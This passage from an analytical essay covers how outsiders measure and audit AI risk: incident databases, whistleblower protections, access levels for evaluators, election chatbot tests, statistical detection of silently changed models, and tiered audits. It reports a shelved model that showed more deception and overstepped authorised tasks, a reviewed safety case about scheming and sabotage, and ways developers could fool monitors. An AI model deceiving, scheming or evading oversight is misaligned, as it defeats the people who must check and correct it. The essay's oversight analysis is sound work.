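Databases also differ in what they count. The 2,000 items in the AI Incident Database by 2024 were reports, and several reports can describe one incident. In the OECD's monitor, a single entry can cover several incidents. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers breaches at three firms, Kelp DAO, Drift Protocol and Zerion, with thefts of over $600 million that year, so a reader could fairly count it as one item or three. The entry includes an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the monitor counted the article.

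Editors must also decide how large a role AI must play for an event to count as an AI incident. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in the Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element in the Binance theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Including the theft adds $6.3 billion to a database's total for the year's losses from AI, but a database that requires AI to be the main cause would leave it out.

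### The missing denominator

Suppose the databases list 30 incidents for one developer's model and 10 for another's, and people held 3 billion conversations with the first model and 200 million with the second. The rates are then 10 and 50 incidents per billion conversations, so the second model's rate is five times as high, even though the first has three times as many listed incidents.

The scram indicator avoids this problem by adjusting for running hours, but only developers have the equivalent figure for AI. Even the total number of conversations would be a crude denominator, since most concern homework, recipes and office work. For harm to people in a mental-health crisis, the right denominator is the number of conversations with such people, which even the developer can only estimate.

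The numerator is incomplete as well, but two lists together give some idea of how incomplete. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They catch and mark some, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With incidents, a case on the first list counts as marked:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose list A has 60 incidents for a year, list B has 40, and 12 are on both. List A therefore includes 12 of the 40 incidents on list B, or 30 per cent. If it also includes 30 per cent of all incidents, the total would be 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so 112 would be on neither.

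The overlap is only 12, so chance could change the estimate considerably. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 191, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 117 to 265.

The range also does not account for bias from shared sources. The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other, but databases that draw on the same newspapers will probably both include a widely reported case and both miss one that no journalist covered. If the true total is 300, independent lists of 60 and 40 would share about 60 × 40 ÷ 300 = 8 cases. If shared press sources raise the overlap to 12, the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200, a third below the true total.

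Matching errors raise the estimate instead. If the two lists describe three of the 12 shared incidents so differently that a researcher fails to pair them, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to about 267. Careful reading can correct these errors but not the underestimate caused by shared sources, so an estimate from two press-based lists is best read as a likely minimum.

It would be better if the second list came from a source other than the press, such as hospitals, insurers or California's emergency office. If that list mainly held cases that had stayed out of the news, it could introduce the opposite bias, but an official with access to both lists could check for this. The estimate would still leave out incidents that had no chance of reaching either list, including many that only a developer's staff know about.

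### Insiders

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

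Users, customers and victims could not have supplied this information, because OpenAI never put the model on sale. The incident would not belong in a database of harms either. Yet it resembles a reactor scram more than the other cases do, because a safeguard worked, nobody was hurt, and a regulator would want to know how often this happens. SB-53 would probably not require OpenAI to report it, since a company's own alignment tests are often designed to provoke deception.

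The episode also showed OpenAI acting cautiously, so a senior manager had little to lose by discussing it. If a company released a model despite such results, the public would depend on a less senior employee with more at stake to report it. That employee might also know of a run that the developer left out of its system card, an omission that no signature, electricity meter or customer can reveal.

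An insider's report is usually very relevant to the figure in question, but incomplete. One employee sees only part of a company, may misread a result and may have a grievance. Staff can also keep quiet for a long time, as they did at Shika. A report is therefore most useful for deciding which documents to demand, which is how Japan's regulator used the tip about Hamaoka.

Legal protection for insiders who report problems is recent and uneven. SB-53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who disclose a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another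 team who came across a deleted test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and many worrying test results don't break any law.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, which matters because some of the people who test models are contractors. The report must still concern a breach of the Act. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

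Contracts can discourage people from speaking out even when the law protects them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but says the company undermines the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also urges the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publish whistleblowing policies. Its grades draw partly on a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered about themselves, so the enforcement of a contract is stronger evidence than a well-written policy.

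Protecting the person who reports a problem does not preserve the evidence. Chubu Electric rewrote some of its earthquake data after the regulator began asking questions, and an AI developer could delete a log of test runs much faster. A regulator that hears of an unreported test should therefore order the company to preserve its logs, as the New York court ordered OpenAI to do, before asking about the result.

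## Tests and observation by third parties

Anyone with an internet connection can test ChatGPT or Claude by asking it questions, without telling the company, but a member of the public cannot test a reactor this way. Third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who test a developer's models or examine its practices, therefore range from campaigners with ordinary accounts to specialists who work inside the company.

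### Six levels of access

What evaluators can learn depends largely on their access, and the developer keeps control of something at every level.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Check the reasoning and compare companies | What it publishes |
| Public product | Ask almost anything | Which version answers, its hidden instructions and filters, and who may have an account |
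| Developer interface | Send thousands of questions automatically, with chosen settings | Which version answers, and which of the app's safeguards also apply here |
| Early access before release | Find faults while there is time to fix them | Which version it lends, for how long, and often what the tester may publish |
| Internal records | Compare reported results with logs, and interview staff | Which records it keeps and hands over |
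| Permanent presence | Watch tests and decisions as they happen | Which meetings and systems are open, and what evidence may leave the building |

More access usually means less freedom to publish. Anyone with an account can post every answer they get without permission, while an evaluator who reads internal logs has normally signed a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

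### Judging a company by its documents

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows how much an independent judge may depend on the companies it grades. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

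Some of that evidence came from outside the companies, including safety benchmarks run by Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety. But to judge how well a company tests for dangerous capabilities, the panel had to rely heavily on system cards and the company's questionnaire answers. If a developer left a bad test run out of both, the panel would have had no way to notice.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire also took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the panel evidence it can reward, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Fifth-placed Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, and sixth-placed Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87, a difference too small to make their order meaningful.

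Documents can support a deeper examination if a developer publishes its reasoning as well as its results. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an adequate understanding of its own situation.
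2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders tested the argument, each working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft, but they otherwise had little contact with the company.

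The reviewers concentrated on the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. They found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this, and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

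The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both cases weaken DeepMind's premise by showing that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. But both were accidents, so they do not show that a model could plan such a change without anyone noticing.

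The reviewers also could not tell from the published documents whether "the model" included its tools, memory and filters, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They did not know how long the safety case was meant to remain valid, or whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini. They recommend that reviewers obtain this information, along with the developer's analysis of possible hazards, and make their own list of routes to harm to compare with the developer's.

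The reviewers worked only from published documents and found real gaps in the argument in about four person-months. However, they could not tell whether DeepMind had already filled some of those gaps in unpublished documents.

### Strangers with an account

Testing the product itself avoids some of this dependence. During 2026 several groups asked chatbots about the US elections without needing a developer's permission. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the research group Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

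Outsiders can test an open-weight model without using the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters, repeat a published test and give the same files to a third person who doubts the result. The developer cannot change the version, close the account or see the questions. Nobody can test a reactor this way, for example by copying Millstone 3 and scramming the copy a thousand times to see whether the pumps start.

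Repeating a test still requires suitable hardware and the original prompts and software. Without them, two honest testers can get very different scores, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did on FrontierMath. The result also applies only to the model as downloaded, and a company that runs it as a service may add filters, while a criminal may retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### The voting test of October 2026

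A larger election test led to a dispute over what the testers had tested. Gardner (2026) announced the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* eight days before the midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters really ask. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

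In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated fact in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample included equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the error rate for the other four averaged about 7 per cent.

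Gardner reports a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies. That is a seventh of Forum AI's figure for election questions. The two groups asked different questions of different sets of products, and they may have differed on what counts as an error. An error rate measured by an outsider depends on the choice of questions and the marking as much as one measured by a developer does.

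NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported the companies' responses. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so a tester who repeated the questions now might not get the same error rate as in October.

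Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A program that uses the developer interface sends questions to the model with instructions and tools chosen by the programmer, whereas the consumer app adds Anthropic's own. The same model can therefore answer a voter's question differently in the app than through the developer interface.

The app is the configuration that matters for most voters who ask Claude directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations in the app during one week were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Other businesses build their own chatbots on the developer interface, and voters who use those get whatever safeguards the business has set up. An error rate for Claude that mixes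 the app with these chatbots may be wrong for both.

Running the same questions through the web interface was the right way to respond to Anthropic, but the strength of that response depends on how many questions the testers repeated. Suppose the true error rate was 33 per cent on the developer interface and 23 per cent in the app. With 50 answers from each, the difference would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the 10-point gap. With 300 from each, the standard error would be under 4 points, and the test would probably detect the gap.

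Anthropic could have helped settle the matter by running the nonprofit's questions through its app and publishing the answers. Only Anthropic can estimate how many people received a wrong answer, because nobody else can count the conversations.

### Detecting a silently changed model

A developer can also change a model, or the instructions around it, between one test and the next. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), led by Sarah Cen, questioned several models repeatedly throughout the campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers warned that the news had not necessarily caused such shifts. A company's update might produce similar ones.

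A statistical test can at least show whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. Suppose a monitor asks a model 200 times to pick a number from one to ten, and the model picks seven in 80 of the trials (40 per cent). A month later, it picks seven in 110 of 200 trials (55 per cent). The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so if nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A monitor that ran the test every day and flagged every gap that large would still get about one false alarm a year.

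Researchers have developed more sensitive tests. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers generated using the original parameters. Answers from 11 of the 31 services differed measurably. A service might, for example, have compressed the model to save money without telling its customers.

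Outsiders have no original to compare a closed model with, so they can only look for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues used the probabilities that some developer interfaces report for each possible next token. They requested one token at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

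Many interfaces do not report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability, because even a slight change in the model can then change which one it picks. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts easily for models that answer without a reasoning stage, and their method cost about one-thirtieth as much as existing methods.

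None of these tests can show whether a change made the model safer or more dangerous. A new type of chip can also alter the answers slightly, even if the model hasn't changed. The tests may miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's first routing bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests in August 2025, a sample of 200 would have contained fewer than two affected answers on average.

A developer could try to deceive a monitor by recognising the monitor's repetitive prompts and sending them to the old model. Hardware attestation would identify the model directly, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Statistical monitoring does not, and it costs so little that many outsiders could do it, using different prompts that would be harder to recognise.

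### What 300 clean trials can rule out

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from those people really ask, and the model gives no dangerous answer. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

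A limit of 1 per cent is very high for a product with a billion users. If each user asked one such question, the result would be compatible with almost 10 million dangerous answers. The tester would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to 1,000 dangerous answers. A program could send that many questions, but somebody would have to mark the answers. If an automatic marker wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, people would have 300 false alarms to read. If it missed the rare dangerous answers, the tester would wrongly report a clean result.

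The questions also have to be a random sample of real use, and the developer holds the logs needed to draw one. Autocomplete suggestions are a sensible substitute for questions about voting, but no equivalent list exists for what people ask in a mental-health crisis or when planning a crime.

Someone trying to misuse a model may need to succeed only once. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, a person who tries it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. So 300 trials without a successful attack are weak reassurance about misuse. An evaluator can learn more by testing the model with its safeguards switched off or by studying how it works internally, but both require the developer's permission.

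### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor could conclude with different amounts of access, time and money. They call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level of assurance | Time and estimated cost | Access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal information | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Skills that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
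| 2. Moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
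| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected the second level to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

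The step from the first level to the second matters most for the figures in a system card. At the first level, an auditor largely accepts what the company says. At the second, the auditor reruns a sample of its evaluations and reads some of the logs, which could expose a developer that had published only the best of ten runs. The auditor would also use statistical tests like those above to check that customers were getting the audited model. But the auditor could still miss a run that the company had deleted or kept out of the sampled logs. Even at the third level, an auditor would be more likely to learn of a hidden evaluation from staff or internal messages than from records of computing time.

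Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can describe what it examined accurately and still give a wrong picture of the company. The auditor may study a well-protected flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may also relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the conclusion no longer applies even though the model is the same. Anthropic raised a similar problem with the voting test when it said that the testers might not have had all its safeguards switched on.

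In December 2025, practice fell well short of the proposal. Most assessments happened once and focused on the model, with little attention to how the company made decisions. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators check the new version, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level.

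METR's team inside Anthropic has since had more access, resembling parts of the higher levels. But Anthropic invited the team in and redacted most of the team's best evidence, so METR has better grounds for its conclusions without readers having much more to check.

Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. They know the practical difficulties well, but they would also benefit if companies had to buy more audits. Their table of what each level would miss is easier to trust than their estimates of cost and readiness, because in it they acknowledge the limits of the services they sell.

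### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Some developers have also given government institutes internal documents and let them read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is more access than most private evaluators get. But as of December 2025, a few developers provided most of this access, and did so voluntarily.

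The US government has since taken a larger role. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for only a few days when it was withdrawn, as the Future of Life Institute notes. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

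In thirty days, about the length of a short audit at the first of the four levels, officials would have time to run standard tests for dangerous skills, but probably not to repeat a wide range of the developer's own evaluations or interview staff in several departments. If the developer kept adjusting the model during those weeks, officials would also need to confirm that the released version matched the one they had tested.

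The public knows little about how the framework operates. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was withholding information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Keeping some test questions secret is reasonable, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker or end up in training data. Those reasons don't apply to the number of models tested, the kinds of test, or whether a bad result delayed a release. The NRC publishes the equivalent details for reactors while withholding sensitive security information.

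The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators in AI companies, much as the NRC places resident inspectors at nuclear plants (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it was not law as of 4 December 2026.

Permanent evaluators could help uncover unreported test runs, which no test of a public product can reveal. Someone who attends the meetings where staff discuss results may hear about a worrying test before anyone decides whether to publish it. But evaluators couldn't check a company's activity as easily as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, who can walk to the control room and see that the reactor is off. They would need access to the right servers and enough skill to know what to look for, and staff could still run a test from home that evening. Their access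 rights under the law would therefore matter more than their presence on site.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

The fee for a deep audit is minor for the largest companies. An audit costing $5 million a year would come to less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The same sum could be prohibitive for a small developer, which is one reason to reserve the higher levels for the most advanced companies. The demand on staff time may be a bigger obstacle, because the engineers who can explain a system to an auditor are often the ones building the next one. Few people have the skills to do the auditing, too.

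Confidentiality is a harder problem. An auditor who sees a model's parameters or training methods could leak them, and rivals may share the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use, such as having auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, and splitting sensitive material among members of the team. These methods protect the company well, but the public then has to trust the auditor's conclusion. A partial solution is to give regulators the full report and the public a shorter one that states what the company removed and why.

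Close access can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise. They depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and a developer that dislikes one report can choose another evaluator for the next. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors failed to stop large frauds, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their income from a few big clients. They want evaluators to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

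Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, but they can still become too close to the company. Some will hope to work there later, and a government that relies on a developer's models for military operations may not want to find fault with them. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They want private auditors to do most of the evaluation and a public body to accredit the auditors and punish negligence.

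Under that arrangement, a developer could still refuse awkward requests unless the law gave auditors a right to the records. Financial auditors who are refused evidence can report that they could not obtain it and withhold a clean opinion. An AI auditor could do the same when a developer will not hand over its full list of test runs, provided the auditor's contract allows it to publish the refusal.
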